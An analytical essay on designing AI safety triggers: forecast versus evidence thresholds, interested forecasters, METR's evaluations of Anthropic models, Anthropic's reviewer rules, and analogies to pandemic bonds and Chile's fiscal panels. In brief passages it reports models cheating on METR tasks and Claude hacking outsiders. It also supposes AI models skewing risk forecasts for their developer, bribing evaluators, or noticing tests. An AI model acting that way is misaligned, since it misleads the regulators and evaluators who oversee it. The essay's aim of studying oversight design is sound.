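In November, METR released a new version of its time horizon plot, with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Their verdict may well be correct, but it is an opinion. If regulators want triggers that respond to research judgment as well as to code that a computer can check, then opinion can set off even an evidence trigger.

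Outsiders also can't observe RAND's second trigger, the share of AI research that AI has automated. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying a related question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

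Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings showed Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

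Someone also has to decide whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Under a voluntary policy, the company makes that decision about its own model, and it may also choose which tests to run. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Even so, evidence is harder to manipulate than a forecast. METR found the cheating, described it, and published all three readings, so a regulator who disliked the usual method could use another. A forecaster who believes the probability is 25 percent but reports 1 percent leaves no comparable record to inspect.

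### How early a trigger must fire

Evidence triggers are weakest when safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at level D and doubles every d months, and that the safeguards take L months. If development continues in the meantime, the trigger must fire no later than

D × 2^(−L/d).

Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that rate, if safeguards take twelve months to prepare, the capability doubles three times before they are ready, so the trigger must fire at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the danger begins when models can do tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the trigger must fire when they can do tasks of 20 hours.

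On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task collection at the time. A regulator with a 20-hour threshold would have relied on readings that METR didn't trust. METR also says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. If this delays the start of the safeguards by two weeks, the threshold has to fall to about 18 hours to compensate.

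The longer tasks METR added in November may make a 20-hour time horizon measurable. But with a four-month doubling time, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the collection useful for only four more months. In the report that accompanied the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

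Measurement errors also shorten lead time. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. If a model's true horizon is 40 hours when METR measures 20, the regulator has eight months left instead of twelve.

A developer could avoid this problem by stopping when the trigger fires, which would keep its models below the dangerous level until its safeguards were ready. Karnofsky's commitments rely on stopping in this way, and Anthropic's early policy needed a buffer only to cover the gaps between tests. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set the trigger about sixfold below the level of concern. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A model just below the trigger could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a third below the level of concern.

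But some laboratories have since withdrawn promises to pause, and a pause at one company doesn't stop its rivals. Karnofsky accepts that early voluntary commitments may need an escape clause in case a less careful developer is close to building a more capable model. A developer that uses the clause keeps increasing its capabilities while it builds the safeguards, and it needs the full year of lead time again.

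### The forecast inside the threshold

In this example, a model that can do 20-hour tasks isn't dangerous. The regulator chose 20 hours because she predicted that the danger would begin at 160 hours, that capabilities would keep doubling every four months, and that the safeguards would take a year. An early evidence trigger therefore contains a forecast made by whoever chose the threshold.

Interested parties can try to influence that forecast. A developer might persuade the regulator that capabilities double every six months and that safeguards take six months to build, so the regulator sets the threshold at 80 hours. If her original assumptions were right, models will go from 80 hours to 160 in four months, and the safeguards will arrive eight months late. An advocate might argue that danger begins at 80 hours and that capabilities double every three months. If safeguards take a year, those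 assumptions put the threshold at 5 hours, which METR's estimates suggest leading models had passed by the end of 2025.

Still, one forecast is easier to defend than a continuous series of them. The regulator can make it in public, explain her assumptions, and invite rivals and outside experts to criticize them. She can do this years before anyone knows which company will reach the threshold first. When a model gets close, there is no new forecast for an employee with a bonus at stake to bias.

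The disadvantage is that the forecast gets out of date. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, a 20-hour threshold gives six months of warning instead of twelve. A forecast trigger could account for the faster progress as soon as people noticed it. But every update would give interested forecasters another opportunity to shade their forecasts.

A regulator can rely less on prediction by moving the threshold closer to the danger, but each doubling of the threshold shortens her lead time by four months. If she waits for the harm itself, she has no lead time, though she needs to predict almost nothing.

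### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds released money for poor countries only after a disease had killed people. The Bank issued them in 2017, after the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa, as part of its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Investors bought $320 million of bonds, and related contracts brought the total insurance to $425 million. The bonds paid high interest, which donor governments helped to fund. In return, investors would lose some or all of their money if one of several listed diseases spread widely enough, and the Bank would pass that money on to poor countries.

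The conditions were strict. For a coronavirus, at least twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. Deaths had to exceed set totals, starting at 250, with at least 20 in a second country, and cases had to be growing according to a statistical formula.

The requirement for a second country was already controversial. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, nearly all of them in that country, so the bonds paid nothing. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, argued in 2019 that the design would deliver money too late to contain an outbreak.

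Covid-19 came next. The World Health Organization learned of the first cases on 31 December 2019, declared an international emergency on 30 January and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The twelve weeks ended in late March, but the firm that checked the conditions did not confirm until 17 April that the outbreak had met them all. The Bank then made about $196 million available to 64 of the world's poorest countries. By then the disease had killed more than 100,000 people. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in twelve weeks, so money that might contain it at the start can do much less by then.

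The Bank defended the bonds as insurance against severe pandemics that crossed borders. The facility also had a separate pool of cash for smaller outbreaks, with looser conditions, which paid for part of the Ebola response in Congo. The bonds can also be defended on commercial grounds, because investors need payout conditions whose risk they can estimate and that recipients can't easily influence. If the bonds had paid out earlier and more often, investors would have demanded more interest or offered less cover.

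These points about insurance are fair. The bonds also paid what the contracts required, without anyone having to persuade an official that Covid was serious. But a scheme meant to fund an early response needed to pay early, as the United Nations' forecast trigger in Cuba did.

Even a death count depends on someone's willingness to report it. A government has a reason to test widely if it needs the money, but it may prefer not to if it fears losing tourists.

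### Combining forecasts and evidence

Designers don't have to choose one kind of trigger. They could let either a forecast or a test result start the action, or require both. Suppose that each trigger alone would fire in time in 70 percent of cases where the danger is real, and would fire in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. If their errors are independent, the combinations work out as follows:

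| Rule | Fires in time when the danger is real | Fires when there is no danger | To block the action, a developer must | To start it, an advocate must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 70% | 10% | keep that trigger from firing | make it fire |
| Either suffices | 91% | 19% | keep both from firing | make one fire |
| Both required | 49% | 1% | keep one from firing | make both fire |

If either a forecast or a test result is enough to trigger the action, advocates have the easier job, because they can ignore the test results and try to influence the forecasters. If the rule requires both, developers have the advantage, since they can accept an alarming forecast and dispute the test, or the reverse. Requiring both also delays the action until the slower of the two arrives, which removes the early warning that the forecast was supposed to provide. It makes most sense when the action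 is so expensive that a false alarm would be a disaster.

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, used a version of the either-or rule. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes the company's promise to strengthen security if its models "reach (or are forecasted to reach)" a high level of risk. Including forecasts allowed OpenAI to act before a test result required it to. But OpenAI would make the forecasts itself, and it had a stake in what they predicted.

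Assuming independent errors favors the either-or rule. A developer who hides a worrying test result keeps the evidence trigger from firing and also lowers the forecasts of everyone who would have seen the result. Because one act can defeat both triggers, the rule could fire in time at a rate much closer to 70 percent than to 91.

A third kind of hybrid works in stages. A forecast triggers minor, reversible steps, such as extra testing or work on customer screening, and evidence triggers disruptive ones, such as a pause. Suppose eight of the twelve months of work on safeguards consist of these minor steps. If a forecast starts that work in time, the evidence trigger has to fire only four months before the danger, at 80 hours instead of 20. A threshold this close to the dangerous level would cause fewer unnecessary pauses, but evaluators would need to measure much longer tasks reliably.

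Developers would then have most to gain by manipulating the test, because it starts the pause. Advocates and companies that sell safeguards would have a reason to push the forecast up, but a false alarm would waste only the cost of preparation. The danger is that developers push the forecast down and preparation never starts, which would leave four months for twelve months of work once the evidence trigger is met.

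Staging makes lying less attractive. In the panel of ten, the employee's cheapest successful lie cost her an expected $44.10. If the forecast triggered only an inexpensive step that would cost her $40, that lie would no longer be worth telling, provided she didn't expect the step to make a pause more likely later. Colleagues who each shaded their forecasts a little could still stop the step at very little cost.

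## Who counts as an interested forecaster

The employee in the panel of ten is an easy case, because she would lose a $5,000 bonus if the pause began. Most stakes are harder to see or measure, and one person can have several that favor opposite outcomes. Regulators therefore need a test they can apply to everyone on a panel.

A simple test of a forecaster's interest is whether, and by how much, her position would change if the trigger fired. Her position includes her money, job, standing and anything else she cares about, except her payment for accuracy.

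The size of a stake matters because nearly everyone has one. Suppose a pause would lower a developer's share price by 10 percent. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000, while someone with $100,000 in an index fund that holds 2 percent of its money in the developer would lose $200. In the panel of ten, reporting 1 instead of 25 costs a forecaster an expected $57.60. The employee would profit on average if this lie had a 0.03 percent chance of changing the result, but the fund investor would need a 29 percent chance, so regulators can reasonably ignore the investor's stake.

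A pause that prevents an epidemic benefits almost everyone. Regulators can set that benefit aside at first because it doesn't distinguish one forecaster from another, but it does matter for forecasters who feel strongly about it.

### What outsiders can see

| Stake | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Shares that would fall during a pause | Holdings, if forecasters have to disclose them |
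| Career | Hoping to work for the developer next year | Past jobs and current offers, but not hopes |
| Reputational | Having published a prediction that AI is harmless | The prediction, but not how much she minds being wrong |
| Ideological | Believing that nobody should build such systems | Public statements, but not private beliefs |
| Political | Having promised voters that AI will keep growing | The promise, but not what breaking it would cost |

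Financial stakes are the easiest to regulate, but they aren't always the largest. A researcher who hopes for a job that pays $300,000 more a year may have far more at stake than a colleague with $5,000 in shares, yet only the shares would appear on a disclosure form.

### Which way each group leans

Developers' staff and shareholders usually expect to lose from a pause, so they may shade their forecasts downward, though even for them the direction isn't certain. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times, the company's newly listed shares were up 8 percent at the time. The rise may have had other causes, and investors may dislike a pause imposed by a regulator more than one the company chooses. Still,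 a shareholder can gain from a pause that prevents a more costly accident.

Rivals gain if only their competitor has to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses alone for six weeks, it loses half its lead. If every company pauses, the lead stays the same and the rival is delayed too. A rival's employee may therefore raise their forecast when the trigger would pause only the competitor, and lower it when the trigger would pause the whole industry.

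Government officials also have a stake in these forecasts. Amodei estimated that American models were six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month pause that applied only in the United States could erase the American lead if the low estimate is right. An American official who wants to protect that lead may shade a forecast downward, and a Chinese official may shade one upward. Officials may also shade forecasts to keep promises or win elections.

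Other investors can have a reason to want a commitment triggered or not, depending on what they have invested in. A pause would hurt someone who has lent money to build data centers, but a new safeguard requirement would help the owner of a company that screens AI users.

Safety advocates tend to lean toward higher estimates of risk, because they may have worked for a pause. Organizations funded by donations to reduce the risk may also lose money if forecasters conclude that it is small. But a safety group that has designed a developer's safeguards may lean toward lower estimates of the chance that those safeguards will fail.

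Forecasters who have made public predictions lean toward whatever would make them look right. Someone who has predicted a disaster by 2028 benefits from a pause because people may take it as proof that the danger was real, and if no disaster follows, she can claim that the pause prevented it.

Evaluators have a reason to lean each way. If they conclude that a model is dangerous, their work becomes more important, but they may also annoy the company that gives them access. METR depends on donations, and AI companies have given it model access and tokens (free use of their models). In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR had not accepted payment from frontier laboratories for running evaluations. But a company can have influence without paying. For the October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*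 by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. (Anthropic has since given METR broader rights to publish.)

### Different answers for different audiences

A developer may have reason to talk up its capabilities to investors and play down its risks to regulators. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filings for a stock market listing, told investors that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the first filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Investors who accept this claim will want to hear that progress is fast.

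In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz repeats several complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including one about a letter to Congress on earlier incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic gave lawmakers a more reassuring account in that case, attributing the incidents to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but later backed away from the letter.

But the company doesn't only reassure lawmakers and excite investors. Its IPO filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies often list many risks before they sell shares, partly because investors can sue over omissions. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still understated the danger. Amodei has also called for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of dangerous models. In reply to Calvin,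 he listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, and said a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes, which is a good reason to define interest by what a person stands to gain or lose rather than by motive.

A difference between two statements doesn't prove shading either. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for AI-driven research in its safety policy, judging by its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one statement is about the company's future progress and the other about a single model.

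A developer can also please both investors and regulators by choosing which part of a forecast to distort. Suppose a safeguard becomes compulsory when the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic reaches 1 percent. The developer tells investors that its next model has an 80 percent chance of matching an expert virologist. It tells the regulator that, if the model does, there is a 1 percent chance that someone will get past its defenses and cause an epidemic. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.8 percent, which is below the threshold. If the honest figure for the defenses is 2 percent, the risk is 1.6 percent and the safeguard should be compulsory. The developer can keep its impressive claim about capability because it understates only the second figure, which investors are less likely to notice.

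### Hard cases

**A former employee with equity.** Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner but could sell only at intervals, and that the company did not let her donate them or give them to a colleague. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of any OpenAI equity.

Suppose someone in her position has $1 million in shares and a pause would cut their value by 10 percent. She would lose $20,000 herself, and her chosen charities would lose $80,000. She presumably cares about those charities, so the pledge reduces her stake but doesn't eliminate it. She counts as interested until she can sell. But if regulators exclude everyone with shares, a company can disqualify its best-informed critics by refusing to let them sell.

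A safety researcher inside a laboratory has a stake in a pause, but its direction is unknown. Her shares may fall during a pause, and her team may grow. During its delay, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Regulators can't tell which effect matters more to her, because nobody knows how much she values a larger team.

**A trader with a large position** may hold AI shares, which are an ordinary financial stake, or may bet on the forecast question itself. A bet on the question rewards accuracy, but it can also give the trader a stake in whether the action is taken. Suppose she owns 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if no disaster happens. If a pause cuts the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent, each contract rises in value from 80 cents to 95, and she gains $15,000. She can also reverse her position within minutes, so a disclosure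 from the day before may show the opposite of her current interest.

A pause may not affect an academic with an industry grant if the developer has already paid it and attached no conditions. If she needs the grant renewed next year, or needs the developer's models for her research, she could lose more from a pause than her share of the original grant. Regulators should therefore ask what she expects to receive as well as what she has received.

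When an AI model forecasts the risk posed by its developer or a rival, the developer clearly has something to gain from the forecast, but whether the model does is contested. Overestimating a rival's risk may force the rival to pause, and underestimating the developer's own risk may let it avoid a pause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 already includes Claude's review of one of the company's own risk assessments. Abaluck also raises the possibility that a laboratory's model will offer an evaluator something in return for a misleading forecast.

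Regulators can test a model in ways they can't test a person. They can give it the same evidence twice with the companies' names swapped and see whether the forecast changes. This works less well if the model can recognize a company from its code or notices that it is being tested.

### Anthropic's rule for reviewers

Anthropic has written down who may review its risk reports. The rule appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. At a minimum:

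- the reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic;
- the people doing the review, and everyone above them in their organization, may not have one either;
- none of these people may have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, which means a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared home.

Including the reviewers' superiors is a strength, because a director who owns shares could pressure a reviewer who owns none. Anthropic also wants reviewers with incentives to be candid. For example, it rules out teams whose income, standing and success depend "entirely" on work with AI companies like Anthropic.

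The word "entirely" makes this example narrow, because it excludes a university group that received 90 percent of its money from AI companies. Anthropic's policy doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a grant counts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

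The conflict rule sets a minimum standard and covers only interests in Anthropic. A reviewer with $1 million in OpenAI shares would meet it, although she might gain if her review slowed Anthropic down. Someone who had left Anthropic a week earlier and sold her shares would also meet it, as would someone who hoped to work there next year. A charity could meet it even if its largest donor owned Anthropic shares, because donors aren't in the reporting chain. Anthropic could still reject any of these reviewers.

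Friendship is missing too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the independence standards for accountants. Those standards may be too strict for a field this small, but friends can influence a reviewer even if they have never lived together.

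The news outlet Transformer has broader rules on financial interests. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning individual shares in any company they cover, or funds that specialize in AI, but allows broad index funds. Transformer doesn't disclose friendships either, but a reporter whose spouse works at an AI company can't cover that company directly and can write about its competitors only if the article discloses the relationship.

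Neither set of rules treats ideological commitment as a conflict of interest. Someone who has campaigned to close Anthropic could review it, as could someone who thinks that every delay causes deaths.

Anthropic's rule applies only to external reviewers, so it doesn't cover the people with the most at stake. Employees write the risk reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic also selects the reviewers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this worries some experts. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice since April. But Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

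Anthropic requires an outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that the company thinks has crossed the AI research threshold and the redactions keep outsiders from judging the risk. The threshold is partly a forecast trigger, because Anthropic can meet it by expecting AI to double the pace of progress, even if it has not observed the doubling. Its November announcement relied on such an expectation. But the review requirement depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic thought its newest model had not, so it could reasonably conclude that a review was not yet compulsory. The trust can still ask for one at any time.

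### Is conviction an interest?

One view is that a strong belief about AI risk doesn't make someone an interested forecaster. A campaigner who thinks the risk is 60 percent expects to gain from a pause only what she thinks everyone else would gain too. Her belief may be mistaken, but a forecast is supposed to express a belief. If regulators exclude people for having reached a conclusion, they will keep those who haven't thought much about the subject or whose views happen to be moderate.

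The other answer is that people often care more about a cause than about money. The forecaster in the earlier example believed 32 percent and could trigger a pause with a threshold of 25 percent by reporting 63 percent. Under that panel's payment rule, the lie costs her an expected $96.10. If she thinks the pause could save thousands of lives, that is a small amount to lose, and she may even feel obliged to lie. An engineer who thinks AI will soon cure cancer could feel just as obliged to understate a forecast.

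The second answer is more convincing when a forecaster disagrees with the rule. Suppose the rule starts a pause when the panel's forecast reaches 20 percent, but a campaigner thinks 2 percent is enough. If the panel's honest forecast is 10 percent, she has a reason to push it above 20. An enthusiast who would accept a pause only at 60 percent has a reason to push a forecast of 30 percent below 20. A worried forecaster who agrees with the threshold has no such reason, unless she trusts her own estimate more than the panel's.

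Regulators could therefore ask each forecaster, before she sees the evidence, what probability would justify the action. This separates her belief about the risk from any wish for the pause. Forecasters could lie here too, but many have already answered the question in public.

A definition that included every kind of stake would be fair, but it might leave almost nobody to ask. If each of the five kinds independently disqualified 40 percent of experts, fewer than 8 in 100 would remain, and a panel of ten would need a pool of about 129. In practice more would remain, because the same people often have several stakes, but the pool is small to begin with. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organizations exist for the reviews it wants. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier laboratories, because it needs to understand the latest safety research.

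Regulators could define "interested" broadly when requiring disclosure and narrowly when excluding forecasters. Similarly, METR tries to reduce its conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. But if regulators exclude only people whose stakes they can measure, they will mostly remove shareholders, who tend to forecast low, and keep campaigners, who tend to forecast high. Suppose the three lowest forecasters in the panel of ten own shares in a developer. Excluding them would raise the mean forecast from 22 to 25 percent, even if all ten were honest.

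## Keeping interested forecasters out

The simplest remedy is to leave interested forecasters off the panel. In the panel of ten, one employee prevented the pause by reporting 1 percent instead of 25. The other nine forecasts averaged 21.7 percent, so the pause would have begun without her on the panel.

The organizers could exclude an interested forecaster without estimating her bias. To correct her forecast instead, they would have to know how far off it was, whether because she shaded it deliberately or because she was sincerely biased.

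Exclusion is also easy to explain without a formula, because most people already expect a judge to step aside from a case about a company whose shares she owns.

Keeping interested forecasters out helps protect the trigger's legitimacy. A pause could cost companies billions of dollars, so those that lose money will look for reasons to reject the forecast behind it. If a rival's employee sat on the panel, they will have a good reason. If the forecast doesn't trigger a pause, critics will point to any panelist who works for a developer that would have had to pause. Either employee may have been honest but would have no way to prove it.

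Excluding interested forecasters may remove the people who know most. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30 percent. An outsider who hasn't seen much of it honestly reports 15, while an insider who believes 30 shades her report to 22. The insider's report is dishonest but closer to 30, so it adds only 0.0064 to her expected Brier score, compared with 0.0225 for the outsider's. Exclusion makes a forecast more accurate only if the insiders' shading and bias add more error than the outsiders' ignorance.

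### How accurate the experts have been

Much of the evidence on expert forecasts of AI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI lab leaders say about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may know something the panel doesn't, or they may be exaggerating to promote their companies.

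Early results suggest that the panel's forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score by any AI model on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress.

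One benchmark is weak evidence, though. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. On a 15-problem test, the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so the experts missed by about three.

Superforecasters, who mostly have no connection with AI companies, have also underestimated AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and members of the public when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks a model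 could complete at that success rate would take a human expert between three and four hours. METR published a measurement of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. An earlier study by the institute found that both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

People who expected much faster progress have been wrong in the other direction. The AI Futures Project, a group led by a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. A panel of only such forecasters would have set off a trigger too early, while median experts would have set it off too late.

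These comparisons provide little evidence about employees of AI companies, because most of LEAP's experts work elsewhere. They include 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 76 from the AI industry. Only 20 of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute's highlights compare experts with superforecasters and the public, but not company employees with other experts. In a separate survey about the economic effects of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) counted 52 "AI industry and policy experts" as one group. That group combines people whom a pause would hurt with people who may have campaigned for one.

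Excluding the 20 company employees would hardly matter on a panel of this size. They are about 6 percent of the 339 people in the four groups, and removing them would move the median by at most ten places in the ranking. On a panel of ten, though, excluding one person can decide the result.

A larger gap in the evidence is that no pause or safeguard depended on any of these forecasts, so employees had little reason to skew theirs. The surveys can show what people know and what they honestly get wrong, but not how they would behave if a forecast could stop their work.

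### How far the choice of pool moves the number

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, a gap that the debate barely narrowed.

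Suppose a regulator used that question with a threshold of 1 percent and took the mean of ten forecasts. Suppose also that every specialist reported 3 percent and every superforecaster 0.38 percent. With two specialists on the panel, the mean would be 0.90 percent, too low to trigger the action. Replacing one superforecaster with a third specialist would raise the mean to 1.17 percent and trigger it, even though no forecaster had lied or changed her mind.

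A regulator who excluded everyone with a career in AI would get an estimate close to the superforecasters' figure. That estimate might be better, because specialists may have chosen their careers out of fear of AI, or worse, because the superforecasters knew less about the technology. The question won't resolve before 2100 unless the specialists' fears come true, so the tournament can't show which group to trust.

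Experts also disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Even a regulator who consults only experts can therefore change the forecast a good deal by choosing which ones to consult.

The pool matters even more when its members also decide the outcome. LEAP asks for the chance that more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Answers of this kind have to be reported carefully. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, now explains that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matches events. The institute had presented this figure as a plain probability but stopped after criticism. Such questions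 are a reasonable way to handle vague concepts in a survey, but in a forecast trigger, whoever picked the panel would be picking both the forecasters and the judges.

### When a rule depends on the forecast

Public finance has a long record of forecasts on which something did depend. A government that predicts strong growth can put off cutting spending or raising taxes, so a finance ministry is an interested forecaster. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. Of these, 26 were European, largely because the euro's budget rules led European governments to publish their forecasts. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they looked:

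| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by | Annual growth too high by |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

Fewer countries published the longer forecasts, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Forecasts of AI disasters are at least as uncertain, so regulators should expect at least as much wishful thinking in them.

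The euro's rules capped member countries' deficits at 3 percent of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries that broke the limit kept forecasting, every year until the crisis of 2010, that their future deficits would fall below it. These forecasts are consistent with shading, but also with governments sincerely planning to obey the rule and then failing.

Frankel argues that the rule made the bias worse, especially in booms. In budget forecasts made two years ahead, each percentage point of output above trend was associated with 0.26 points of extra optimism across all countries, and 0.51 points among countries bound by the rule. His regressions for the rule-bound countries have no separate term for booms in other countries, so they don't test this difference directly. The evidence is still closer to the case of an AI trigger than any survey is, because these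 forecasters had something to lose.

### Chile's expert panels

Frankel proposes copying Chile, which took two important forecasts away from its finance ministry. Chile's budget rule sets a target for the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if output and the price of copper, the main export, were at their long-run levels. Higher estimates of these levels allow the government to spend more. Since 2001, a panel of outside experts has estimated trend growth, and since 2003, another has estimated the long-run copper price.

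The panels faced their hardest test during the copper boom that peaked in 2008, when the government was under intense pressure to treat the high price as permanent and spend the money. Frankel's *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011) describes how the copper panel judged most of the increase to be temporary, so the government had to save the revenue from it. The budget surplus reached almost 9 percent of GDP. The price fell the next year, and the government spent heavily to soften the recession.

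Frankel calculates that Chile's official forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4 percent of GDP for the budget balance. But 24 of the 33 years in these averages, which cover 1977 to 2009, came before the first expert panel existed. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also made pessimistic budget forecasts on average, so expert panels may not be the only way to avoid optimism.

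Fuentes, Schmidt-Hebbel and Soto (2020), in *Fiscal Rule and Public Investment in Chile*, give a less favorable account. Chile's surpluses averaged 1.2 percent of GDP in the decade before the rule and 0.3 percent between 2001 and 2019. Official growth forecasts since 2001 have been too high by an average of 0.8 percentage points, the reverse of what Frankel found for his longer and earlier period.

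The panels also made mistakes. Their estimates of trend growth for 2003 to 2019 were, on average, 0.7 percentage points a year higher than later estimates. Fuentes and colleagues suggest that this was due to an unexpected slowdown, too much weight on old data, and reliance on a single economic model, none of which involves a stake in the forecast. The copper panel also relied heavily on recent prices, so its forecasts were too low during the boom and too high afterwards. Some of the saving that made Chile famous may have been a lucky result of those low forecasts.

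The copper panel may still be following the market. CNN Chile's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the panel raised its long-run price from $4.38 a pound to $5.37, in a year when market prices had risen about 40 percent. Matías Acevedo, a former budget director, called the new figure optimistic in La Tercera's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026) and warned against increasing spending because of it.

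The ministry also kept other ways to influence the result. It combines the experts' answers into one figure, and it forecasts inflation, the exchange rate and mining output itself. In 2009, when revenue collapsed, the finance minister lowered the target and changed the definition of the structural balance to count temporary tax cuts as part of the economic cycle. The experts' independence didn't prevent either step, because he didn't need to change their forecasts. His successor restored the earlier definition a year later.

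More recently, Chile has missed its targets by a growing margin. Torres (2026), an academic at a Chilean policy center, calculates that the structural balance fell short by 0.6 percent of GDP in 2023, 1.4 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, even though the government had relaxed the 2025 target. She points to repeated overestimates of revenue. Chile's independent fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, had also warned about the overestimates, and in its *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025) it called the 2024 miss extraordinary for a year without a crisis.

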